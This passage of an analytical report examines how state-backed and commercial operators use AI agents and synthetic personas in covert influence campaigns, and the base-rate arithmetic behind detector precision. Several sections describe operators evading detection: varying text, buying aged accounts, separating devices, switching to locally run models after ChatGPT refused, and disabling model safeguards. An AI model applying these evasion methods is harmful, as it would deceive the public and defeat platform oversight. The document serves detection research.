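IntelEye disputes this. In The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), co-founder Maor Sellek says that the company "does not operate influence campaigns" and that its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese open model, was defensive research into how people could misuse such models. He says the company bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but that only about 1,000 were operational and their comments did little to boost engagement. Posting on both sides is consistent with his explanation,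 since a test needs no political preference, but also with an attempt to stir up argument. The motive makes little difference for detection, because the accounts hid who was running them.

Whether the agents created the accounts or the company bought them matters more, because it affects the profile features. The share of accounts that work also matters. If only one in ten works, each working account costs ten times the dealer's price, which raises R and makes careful behaviour more worthwhile. Sellek's figures do not show why the other 9,000 were not in use. Platforms may have suspended them, the dealer may have sold accounts that did not work, or IntelEye may never have activated them. Only suspensions would be evidence that platforms can make agents expensive to run.

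### Followers and old accounts

Other operators have not had to build an audience because they used accounts that already had one. Defense One (2026) reports that Clemson researchers found 36 TikTok accounts, each with 10,000 to 80,000 followers, that switched from marketing to politics aligned with Russian narratives after January 2026. According to Meta, a Russian network activated dormant Pages that had posted legitimate news and renamed them all at the same time before it launched its campaign in Hungary. The simultaneous renaming is a much better clue than anything in the Pages' earlier history.

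An audience appears to be worth more to an operator than good writing. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), some posts that operators had generated in the same batch received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. An established account is therefore still hard to replace, even when text is easy to generate. This is the best reason to think that premise 4 could still hold in some form when operators use AI, because they cannot generate 80,000 real followers the way they generate new biographies.

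Operators may not keep the traits that a detector looks for. They have the most reason to avoid copied text and suspicious connections on their most valuable accounts, so a detector may do worst on the accounts that reach the most people.

### Meta's three trends

Meta found three trends in how the networks it removed used AI. They affect different terms of the inequality.

Operators first used AI to generate profile photographs. Full-stack synthetic personas add videos, biographies and research articles for the same invented person. A Russian network created such personas to pose as analysts and former officials at the "International Burke Institute", a fake think tank. AI makes each replacement persona cheaper to produce. However, this network's Pages had only about 200 followers, and its Instagram accounts had about the same.

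Some operators have also connected AI models to software that writes and publishes content automatically. Meta describes an Israeli commercial network with 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts, most of which existed to comment on the network's main accounts. The software wrote comments that fitted each post, which saved the operators much of the work of commenting. The network is probably not IntelEye's, since its listed targets don't include Israel, but it could belong to the other Israeli company in the press reports.

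The third trend is AI-generated video, which both state-linked operators and firms for hire used. The Armenian network generated videos that matched the profile pictures of its invented people, and Meta thinks this would previously have taken a lot of manual work. In most of the cases Meta reviewed, forensic analysis could still identify the videos as AI-generated.

The Israeli network is also the strongest case for premise 4. It apparently worked for several clients and targeted eight countries, with anti-government messages in one and anti-immigrant messages in another, but Meta found the same tactics each time. Main accounts posed as local brands or activists, and clusters of automated accounts boosted them, an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child". The operators could use AI to vary every comment, but without the boosting they would have had little to sell. This is what premise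 4 requires of a trait, though we cannot tell from one firm's habits whether unrelated operators share it.

A network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria complicates the prediction that AI will remove traits that are easy to change. Its operators used language models to write unique articles for their websites, but one cluster of accounts still posted identical messages in quick succession. Rewording the messages would have taken almost no effort. Perhaps the operators had lost too few accounts to care, or never thought of doing it. The inequality describes what a well-informed operator would do, but real operators can be careless for years.

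### How Meta's view has changed

In 2025 Meta judged that its behavioural and technical defences remained robust against operations that used AI. In its 2026 report, Meta still considers behavioural detection effective but is more cautious. It says that the underlying dynamics have shifted and that the next phase may depend less on the quality of content than on scale and the speed of adaptation. Greater scale and faster adaptation are both problems for a detector that needs retraining after each change.

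The evidence that detection remains effective is that behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis led Meta to the networks it removed. This would be true of any network Meta found, and the report doesn't estimate how many it missed. The evidence also doesn't concern a single classifier. Four of the nine shorter case summaries explain how Meta discovered the network. Meta found three through its own investigations and the fourth, the Burke Institute, through a lead from OpenAI. Signals that work very well for a team that already has a suspect can still be too weak to pick accounts out of an entire platform.

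### Reports for a superior

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, describes "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America that mainly sought to damage Ukraine's reputation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content.

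The operation hid behind a research organisation, the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Center's employees in Latin America produced much of its published research and apparently had no idea who they worked for. A search for AI-operated accounts would not find these employees, who were real people acting in good faith. The operators used ChatGPT for some deception, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. Although the operation used AI largely for paperwork, OpenAI rated its impact Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level and a higher rating than that of any operation that used AI mainly to mass-produce posts.

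Other operations produced similar paperwork. The operators of "Sneer Review" asked ChatGPT for a performance review of their own operation, according to an NPR report carried by WEKU (2025). OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably originating in China, that edited work reports and produced comments and cartoons about American technology policy. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, according to DiResta.

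This affects premise 4 because the inequality depends on what the operator values. An operator who reports to a superior may care less about reaching the public than about producing results that look good. If the superior counts posts or ads, the operator has little reason to give up a high-volume habit just because a platform blocks most of the output. That could help explain why Doppelganger persisted, though no source gives the terms of its contracts. Detectors could still use the trait, but it would be less dependable than premise 4 assumes. The operator would be keeping it because nobody rewards a change, and a client could change that simply by asking for real readers.

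These reports also need careful reading, because staff have good reason to exaggerate when they write to their superiors. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) summarises the Russian use as updating bosses, and flattering updates can't be treated as measurements. In the Chinese case below, OpenAI searched public websites for matching activity and found some that was consistent with the described tactics. That was a sensible check, but it doesn't confirm the claimed scale.

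### What changed and what stayed

Across these cases, operators changed the publicly visible parts of their campaigns most freely. Usually, only a company or government with its own records can see what stayed the same.

| Part of the operation | What operators did | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and country | Changed them whenever the assignment changed | Anyone |
| Persona and format | Added news brands, institutes and invented people | Anyone |
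| Volume | Kept mass advertising and added small networks beside it | Mainly the platform |
| Contractors and staff | Often kept them | Governments, platforms, some journalists |
| Domains | Bought new addresses but reused redirect techniques | Anyone who follows the links; registrars |
| Payment | Paid for most ads in US dollars | The platform and payment companies |
| Devices and connections | Kept them apart in the more careful networks | The platform |
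| Account suppliers | Bought from dealers or account farms | The platform and the dealers |
| Models | Combined hosted models with their own | The provider, if it hosts the model |

Operators can keep running troll accounts after their organisation closes. Meta traced one 2026 network, active in Ukraine, Libya and elsewhere, to Russians including some whom investigators had previously suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, which closed in 2023. The new network used local phone numbers, stolen accounts and invented opinion-research Pages. The agency's old accounts were the best training data for Saeed and colleagues' detector. A test of whether it still recognises the agency's former staff would be valuable, but nobody has reported one.

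The entries for payment and devices are less certain. Meta lists the currencies that operators used, including Guatemalan quetzales for the Burke Institute, but does not report that payment records connected one campaign to another. Devices can connect campaigns only if the operator reuses them. One Iranian network assigned separate staff and devices to each of its brands, and another used clean devices and proxies to avoid overlaps. These operators evidently thought the protection was worth the expense, so technical traces can change between campaigns even when they are hidden.

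Outsiders generally cannot see what operators keep the same between campaigns, but domains are the main exception. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes Doppelganger as a system in which websites hold the articles and memes, while Telegram networks and groups of X accounts distribute them. EU DisinfoLab, which first exposed Doppelganger in 2022, promotes the Information Manipulation Sets framework for attributing such campaigns using technical evidence. Meta also publishes technical indicators from its takedowns, but only after it has removed the accounts.

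A familiar contractor or redirect technique can reveal that a known operator has returned under a new name, but not expose an operator nobody has identified before. Account dealers are a partial exception because unrelated operators may buy from the same dealer, but so may ordinary spammers. None of the 45 features in Saeed and colleagues' detector measures contractors, payments, domains or devices. The detector mostly measures traits that an operator can now change at little cost. Premise 4 therefore has the most support for amplification and for the cost of gaining real followers, and little for profile text or writing style.

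### What a model provider can see

A company that hosts an AI model can connect accounts that look unrelated on a social media platform. OpenAI (2025) says it studies patterns in an actor's behaviour rather than single exchanges with a model. In one case in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), an actor posed as US-based Chinese immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors. OpenAI could see that the same actor was writing for all of these personas, which looked like different people to readers.

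OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the operators in the Burke Institute case wrote their prompts in Russian and asked ChatGPT to remove any clue that they were Russian. The platforms received only the edited English text. One operator also used ChatGPT to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels about five countries and to summarise the channels' activity in Russian, which tied the channels to the same operation.

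The operators used ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts, but that was enough to expose a much larger operation. OpenAI found that the institute's website articles did not come from its models, and that 34 of the 36 it sampled were copies of work published elsewhere. After OpenAI shared the information, Meta removed 24 accounts and Pages. A classifier that judged each account separately might have had little to work with, because these accounts had few followers.

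This source of evidence depends on the operator using a provider's computers. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can also run on private hardware. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, points out that no company can then shut the system down. The provider also can't see the operator's prompts, the language they are written in, batches of comments meant for several accounts or drafts of reports, and it doesn't learn which requests its safeguards would have refused. In most of the agent-run campaigns, the operators had switched those safeguards off.

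The Chinese operation in OpenAI's February 2026 report shows how easily an operator can switch to other AI models. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same person later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The status reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models. OpenAI learned about those models only through these editing requests.

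Provider reports are thus becoming a less reliable measure of AI use in influence campaigns. When OpenAI sees operators write memos but hardly any posts, people may be writing the posts, or operators may be generating them with another model that OpenAI can't observe. The reports also probably miss the most automated campaigns, because operators who want agents to open accounts and post continuously have good reason to avoid a provider that can ban them. Platforms still receive the accounts' posts, connections and payments whichever model runs them, so platforms must do almost all of the detection for these campaigns.

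## Base rates and false alarms

A platform looking for covert campaigns has better data than any outsider, but it also has to search among far more innocent accounts. Premise 5 of the argument for transfer is that the traits a detector relies on are rare enough among legitimate accounts for most flags to be right. Whether most flags are right depends on the detector's error rates and on how common the target accounts are. Researchers have measured error rates, but hardly anyone has measured how common the targets are.

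### From error rates to precision

Let *r* be recall, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate. Among *N* accounts there are *bN* targets, and the detector flags *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* accounts are legitimate, and it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

precision = r × b / [r × b + f × (1 − b)]

For the best version of Saeed and colleagues' detector, *r* is 94.5% and *f* is 1.75% (11 of 629 ordinary accounts). If both rates held on a platform with a million accounts, the results would be:

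| Base rate | Targets | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,447 | 17,313 | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 945 | 17,471 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 94 | 17,486 | 0.5% |

The false flags hardly change from row to row, because nearly everyone is innocent in all three cases. Only the correct flags become rarer.

This is quicker to see with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an account is a target by *r*/*f*, which is about 54 here, so most flags are right only if the odds before the flag are better than 1 to 54. Premise 5 therefore holds for this detector when more than about one account in 55 is a target.

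Most of the other versions flagged none of the 629 ordinary accounts, but this sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate of about one in 200. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false flags is (1 − *f*)^629, which is still 5% when *f* is about 0.48%. At that rate, precision would be about 17% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, even with a recall of 94.5%, which none of those versions achieved.

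To get most flags right at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector would need a false positive rate below about 1 in 10,600. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would require testing it on about 32,000 ordinary accounts without wrongly flagging any.

### The 116 accounts again

Saeed and colleagues ran the detector on 2,696 users of an imitation Twitter app, and it flagged 116. At a false positive rate of 1.75%, it would wrongly flag about 47 of 2,696 ordinary accounts, so roughly 40% of the 116 could be false alarms.

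The arithmetic also works backwards, from the share of accounts flagged to the base rate:

b = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

The detector flagged 4.3% of the accounts, which implies a base rate of about 2.8%, or 74 trolls among the accounts. It would have caught about 70 of those trolls and wrongly flagged 46 ordinary users.

This estimate assumes that the error rates also apply to a very different population. State campaigns had used the app, so trolls may have been more common among its users than on Twitter generally. But the detector also treats apps with suspicious names as a warning sign, and all 2,696 people had used one. The false positive rate was therefore probably higher for them than for the 629 accounts from a random feed. If it was 4.3%, all 116 flags could be false alarms.

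### How common the targets are

Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. At 5%, the detector's precision would be 74% if it caught every kind of fake account equally well and every kind counted as a target. But Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts personal profiles for pets and businesses as fake, and says that many of the harmful accounts belong to spam campaigns run for money. Covert influence accounts are a small part of the total, and some may not be included because they are stolen accounts that once belonged to real people.

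The number of accounts Meta removes is far larger. It acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. The total for the year was 3.5 billion (PPC Land, *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds*), close to the 3.60 billion people who used at least one of Meta's apps on an average day in June 2026 (Meta, 2026). Meta catches many of the fake accounts within minutes of their creation, so these totals do not mean that half of all users are fake. The base rate depends on when a platform screens, because a brand-new account is much more likely to be fake than one that has survived for a year. However, screening new accounts does not stop operators who buy old ones.

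Meta's *Scam Protection Center* (2026) adds that, of the fake accounts the company removed in the last quarter of 2025, it found 99.9% before anyone reported them. The calculation leaves out fake accounts that neither Meta nor its users noticed, so the figure doesn't measure recall.

The best available count of accounts in influence campaigns comes from Meta's August 2026 report. The networks it describes individually had a total of 470 Facebook accounts and 1,243 Instagram accounts. These 1,713 accounts amount to about one for every 2.1 million of Meta's 3.6 billion daily users. This is only a rough lower estimate. It leaves out undiscovered networks and the accounts behind Doppelganger's mass advertising, and Meta's user total counts people, some of whom have several accounts. Even if the real number were a hundred times higher, the base rate would be about one in 21,000, and only one in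 390 of the detector's flags would be right.

The base rate depends heavily on which accounts count as targets, as X's figures show. Nitzberg (2026) reports in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* that the company found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts in one bot farm, 200 of which posted in ways that could manipulate the debate over American AI and energy policy. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X did not explain what the rest were doing. They may have sent spam, pushed other political messages or been held in reserve.

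Depending on the answer, the farm contained from 200 to 200,000 influence accounts. On a hypothetical platform with 500 million accounts, the base rate would be 1 in 2.5 million at the low end and 1 in 2,500 at the high end. The detector's precision would be about 0.002% in the first case and 2% in the second.

Other estimates count messages instead of accounts. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026) cites work by Ng and Carley, who estimated that bots generate roughly 20% of social media conversation about global events. If each bot posts 25 times as often as a person, a fifth of the messages can come from 1% of the accounts. Many of those bots may also be harmless, such as automated news feeds.

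*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) measured AI-written text in 51 Reddit forums from 2022 to 2024. The study kept only comments of at least 250 tokens (words or parts of words), which left 9.0 million of 38.1 million, and labelled a comment as machine-written only if its detector gave that a probability of 99% or more. Such comments were rare overall, and their highest monthly share was 8.5% in r/teenagers, 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice and 1.3% in r/politics.

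The low figure for politics is mildly reassuring, although the study could not assess short comments, and a strict threshold misses a lot of AI text. The figure for r/teenagers may be too high. La Cava and colleagues describe that forum's share as high throughout a period that began almost a year before ChatGPT's release, so people probably wrote some of the comments counted as AI text. None of these figures measures the share of accounts that an AI system runs covertly, because a machine-written comment can also come from a teenager trying out a chatbot.

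### The dispute over bot detection

The most familiar estimate, that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts behave like bots, has a doubtful history. Wang and colleagues still cite studies reporting it in their 2026 paper on TRACE-Bot. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, point out that the 15% came from an early version of Botometer, whose results the researchers had not checked by hand. A later version of Botometer then used 15% as its assumed base rate to convert scores into probabilities.

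Gallwitz and Kreil consider this kind of reasoning circular. A classifier that wants to make as few errors as possible should call an account with features *x* a bot only if

p(bot) × p(x | bot) > [1 − p(bot)] × p(x | human)

Here p(bot) is the base rate, which the researchers are trying to find. If they expect many bots, they will choose a low threshold and find many. Keller and Klinger reported that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in May 2019 with the same threshold and got 51.8%. With the more common threshold of 2.5 out of 5, they got 67%.

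The objection invalidates studies that simply count flags. Researchers can still make estimates with the backward formula, which needs no assumed base rate, if they know the recall and the false positive rate in the population they are studying. Botometer's false positive rate, however, varied widely. It wrongly flagged 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter in April 2018 but only 0.4% in May 2019, possibly because its developers had added them to the training data in the meantime. In May 2019 it also flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa.

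Gallwitz and Kreil also inspected flagged accounts by hand, and they report similar checks by two other teams:

| Population | Flagged accounts checked | Automated accounts found |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 |
| Users who posted about vaccines, 2017–2019 | 121 | 5 |
| Users in the debate about masks | 29 | 0 |
| Users with opinions on COVID-19 vaccines | 68 | 1 |

Overall, 6 of the 327 flagged accounts (about 2%) were automated, and none of the six seems to have been malicious. One was a Dutch feed of research jobs. The people Botometer had flagged included paediatricians, a former director at the World Health Organization, and someone whose only post asked Microsoft for help with an account.

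These checks are strong evidence of a false positive problem but weaker evidence that there were no malicious bots. Finding none among 109 accounts is compatible with a true share of up to 2.7%, which would be about 7,300 of the 270,572 flagged followers. In the first vaccine study, 11 of the 132 sampled accounts had disappeared before anyone could inspect them, and deleted accounts may well include more bots than surviving ones. Gallwitz and Kreil wrote in 2022 that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot, but Linvill and Warren found a network of them in 2024.

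Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, show that the choice of measure can hide the effect of base rates. Over three months, they collected daily Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts, about 40% of them bots, then resampled the data so that bots made up 15%. The AUC stayed at 0.85 because it doesn't depend on the ratio of bots to humans. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, fell from 0.77 to 0.50. In a sample combining German politicians with mostly English-language bots, it fell from 0.81 to 0.30, where guessing would score 0.15.

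Botometer has also scored well in tests, but those scores don't show what share of the accounts it flags are false alarms. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) cites an independent test in which the tool reached over 90% accuracy on most bot datasets. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cites an AUC of 0.99 for the fourth version, while acknowledging that it produces both false positives and false negatives. Accuracy on a dataset that contains only bots measures recall, so the 90% figure is not evidence about false positives, and AUC does not change with the base rate. A tool can do well on both measures and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags among a political party's followers.

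The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. According to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, Botometer's developers advised users against picking an arbitrary score and treating every account above it as a bot, but many researchers did so anyway.

Newer detectors face the same difficulty. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) scored 100 unlabelled Twitter accounts, of which 16% exceeded a bot probability of 0.5 and 6% exceeded 0.7. The highest scores went to accounts with hardly any followers or posts, blank profile fields and long numbers in their usernames. The paper treats this pattern as plausible but only suggestive. That caution is justified, because more than a fifth of the accounts that Botometer had wrongly flagged among the German followers had posted only one tweet.

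### What AI does to the base rate and the false alarms

AI can improve a detector's precision by making the accounts it targets more common. If an operator no longer needs staff, running ten times as many accounts may cost little more, and a larger share of the detector's flags would then be correct. But the number of accounts would have to grow enormously for precision to become high. The largest relevant stockpile is the roughly 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that Meta found in Pakistan. If an operator had used them all for influence campaigns, they would have been about one in 6,300 of Meta's daily users, more than 300 times as many as the accounts in the networks described above. The 2024 detector's precision would still be below 1%.

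Many of the new AI-run accounts will have purposes other than political influence. The August report describes a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated posts to find victims for gift-card fraud. A platform would want to remove these whatever its detector was designed to find, but a researcher who counted them as political trolls would greatly overestimate foreign influence.

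Meanwhile, legitimate accounts may come to look more like the targets. Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots can act online for their owners. If such an agent posts on a schedule, writes in a language model's style and rarely returns to a conversation, a detector trained on covert agents has good reason to flag it. The overall false positive rate is a weighted average:

f = (1 − q) × f_human + q × f_agent

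where *q* is the share of legitimate accounts that agents run. Suppose that *q* is 5% and that the detector flags 30% of these agents but still only 1.75% of everyone else. The overall rate rises from 1.75% to about 3.2%. At a base rate of 1 in 100, precision drops from 35% to 23%, and the number of covert accounts would have to rise by about 80% just to bring it back.

Platforms can avoid some false alarms by excluding accounts openly labelled as AI. A covert operator who adopted the label could no longer pose as a person. But owners of personal agents may forget the label or prefer not to use it, and flagging their agents is a false alarm if the purpose is to find campaigns.

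Detectors can also wrongly flag people who use AI to write their own posts. La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments were most common in forums for technical knowledge and social support, and often came from a small fraction of users. Someone who uses a chatbot to answer questions in a second language could easily be in that group. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* advises platforms to rely less on content and more on behaviour as language models spread. This should prevent many of these false alarms, but the paper says behaviour is a weak signal for accounts that seldom post.

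Nobody can measure these effects well without confirmed examples of covert AI-operated accounts. Reddit's filters caught 21 of the 34 accounts in the r/changemyview experiment, but even if these were 34 independent cases, a 95% interval for recall would run from about 45% to 76%. One team ran all of them, so recall for other operators is even less certain. Measuring false alarms also requires confirmed innocent agents, which no archive of takedowns contains.

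### Smaller groups and clusters

Investigators can raise the base rate by searching where targets are likely to be. Suppose they pick 10,000 accounts that promote a suspicious website, and 300 of them are trolls. At its published error rates, the 2024 detector would flag 283 trolls and 170 other accounts, a precision of about 63%.

However, ordinary people who promote the same website probably resemble the trolls more closely than random users do. If that triples the false positive rate, precision drops to about 36%. The search also misses every troll outside the group, and investigators need a reason to pick the website. Preselection works best for following up a lead, but campaign-agnostic detection is meant to find operators when there is no lead.

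Meta uses narrow searches against terrorist organisations. Experts investigate a network, then build automated tools aimed at that type of account and keep the tools running to stop the group from returning. Meta says the experts' involvement ensures high precision but publishes no figure for it.

Another option is to judge clusters of accounts together, using the coordination networks described earlier. This creates a new source of chance errors, because 10,000 accounts form

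10,000 × 9,999 / 2 ≈ 50 million pairs

If one innocent pair in 10,000 looks similar by chance, a network of 10,000 accounts contains about 5,000 false links, so each account has one on average. If the rate doubles and the links fall at random, about 80% of the accounts form a single connected cluster. An investigator who treated every connected group as a campaign would then accuse most of the accounts.

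Requiring closed groups, in which every account is linked to every other, greatly reduces false alarms. With one false link for every 10,000 pairs, the expected number of trios in which all three accounts are linked by chance is only about 0.17, so an investigator would rarely see one. But this calculation assumes that links are independent, and links among people who share an interest are not. A mistake about a cluster also affects everyone in it.

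### Second tests and audits

Requiring two tests to agree reduces false alarms if the tests make different mistakes. Suppose that a second test has the same error rates as the 2024 detector and that its errors are independent. If a platform flags only the accounts that both tests identify as trolls, recall falls to 89%, but the false positive rate falls from 1.75% to 0.03%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision rises from 5% to about 75%.

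Real tests rarely make independent errors. If the second test wrongly flags half of the ordinary accounts that the first one flagged, precision reaches only about 9%. *Insights into elections* ran three bot detectors, Botometer, DeBot and Bot-hunter, on conversations about the 2018 US midterm elections. Agreement between such tools is useful, but all three might flag an unusually active volunteer. Different kinds of evidence, such as a platform's login records or the prompts a model provider can see, are more likely to clear that person.

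Trained reviewers can estimate precision to within about five percentage points by examining 400 randomly chosen flags. Missed accounts are much harder to audit. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a recall of 94.5%, only about one in 180,000 unflagged accounts is a target, so reviewers could work for years without finding one.

Meta publishes figures of this kind for content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram was removed by mistake, and that these mistakes made up about one in ten removals. The second figure is tolerable only because rule-breaking content is fairly common. If only one item in 10,000 were a target, wrongly removing 0.1% of all items would make at least ten out of eleven removals mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision in the first half of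 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

Meta gives no equivalent percentages for suspended accounts. The percentages it does give also depend on the reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in how the company trained its reviewers. Judging whether a picture contains nudity is much easier than judging whether a stranger with ordinary opinions works for a foreign contractor, so an audit of troll accounts could produce a precise number that mostly reflects what reviewers believe trolls look like.

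### Setting the threshold

A platform's best threshold depends on what it does with a flag. If an account has a probability *p* of being a target, acting on it makes sense when the expected harm of a miss exceeds the expected harm of a false alarm:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

This is the same as

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If suspending an innocent person is nine times as bad as leaving a troll in place, the platform should suspend only accounts that are more than 90% likely to be trolls. If a flag only sends the account to a reviewer, and a wasted review is a twentieth as bad as a missed troll, a probability just under 5% is enough. At a base rate of 1 troll in 1,000 accounts, an account flagged by the 2024 detector has a 5.1% chance of being a troll, which is barely enough to justify a review and far too low to justify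 a suspension.

Reviewing accounts in stages makes use of this difference. Among a million accounts with 1,000 trolls, the detector would flag about 18,400, which would take one reviewer more than a year at 50 accounts a day. Suppose that reviewers correctly confirm 80% of the flagged trolls and wrongly confirm 2% of the other flagged accounts. The platform would then suspend about 756 trolls and 349 innocent people, a precision of 68%. The detector and reviewers together would satisfy premise 5, though 349 wrongful suspensions might still be too many.

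The rule also requires real probabilities, which classifier scores often are not. A score of 0.9 from a model whose developers assumed equal numbers of trolls and ordinary users means odds of 9 to 1 that the account is a troll. If trolls are actually 15% of the population, the same evidence gives a probability of 61%. If they are one in 1,000, it gives 0.9%. A platform that does not know its base rate can still use the scores to decide which accounts to examine first, but not to estimate how likely any one account is to be a troll.
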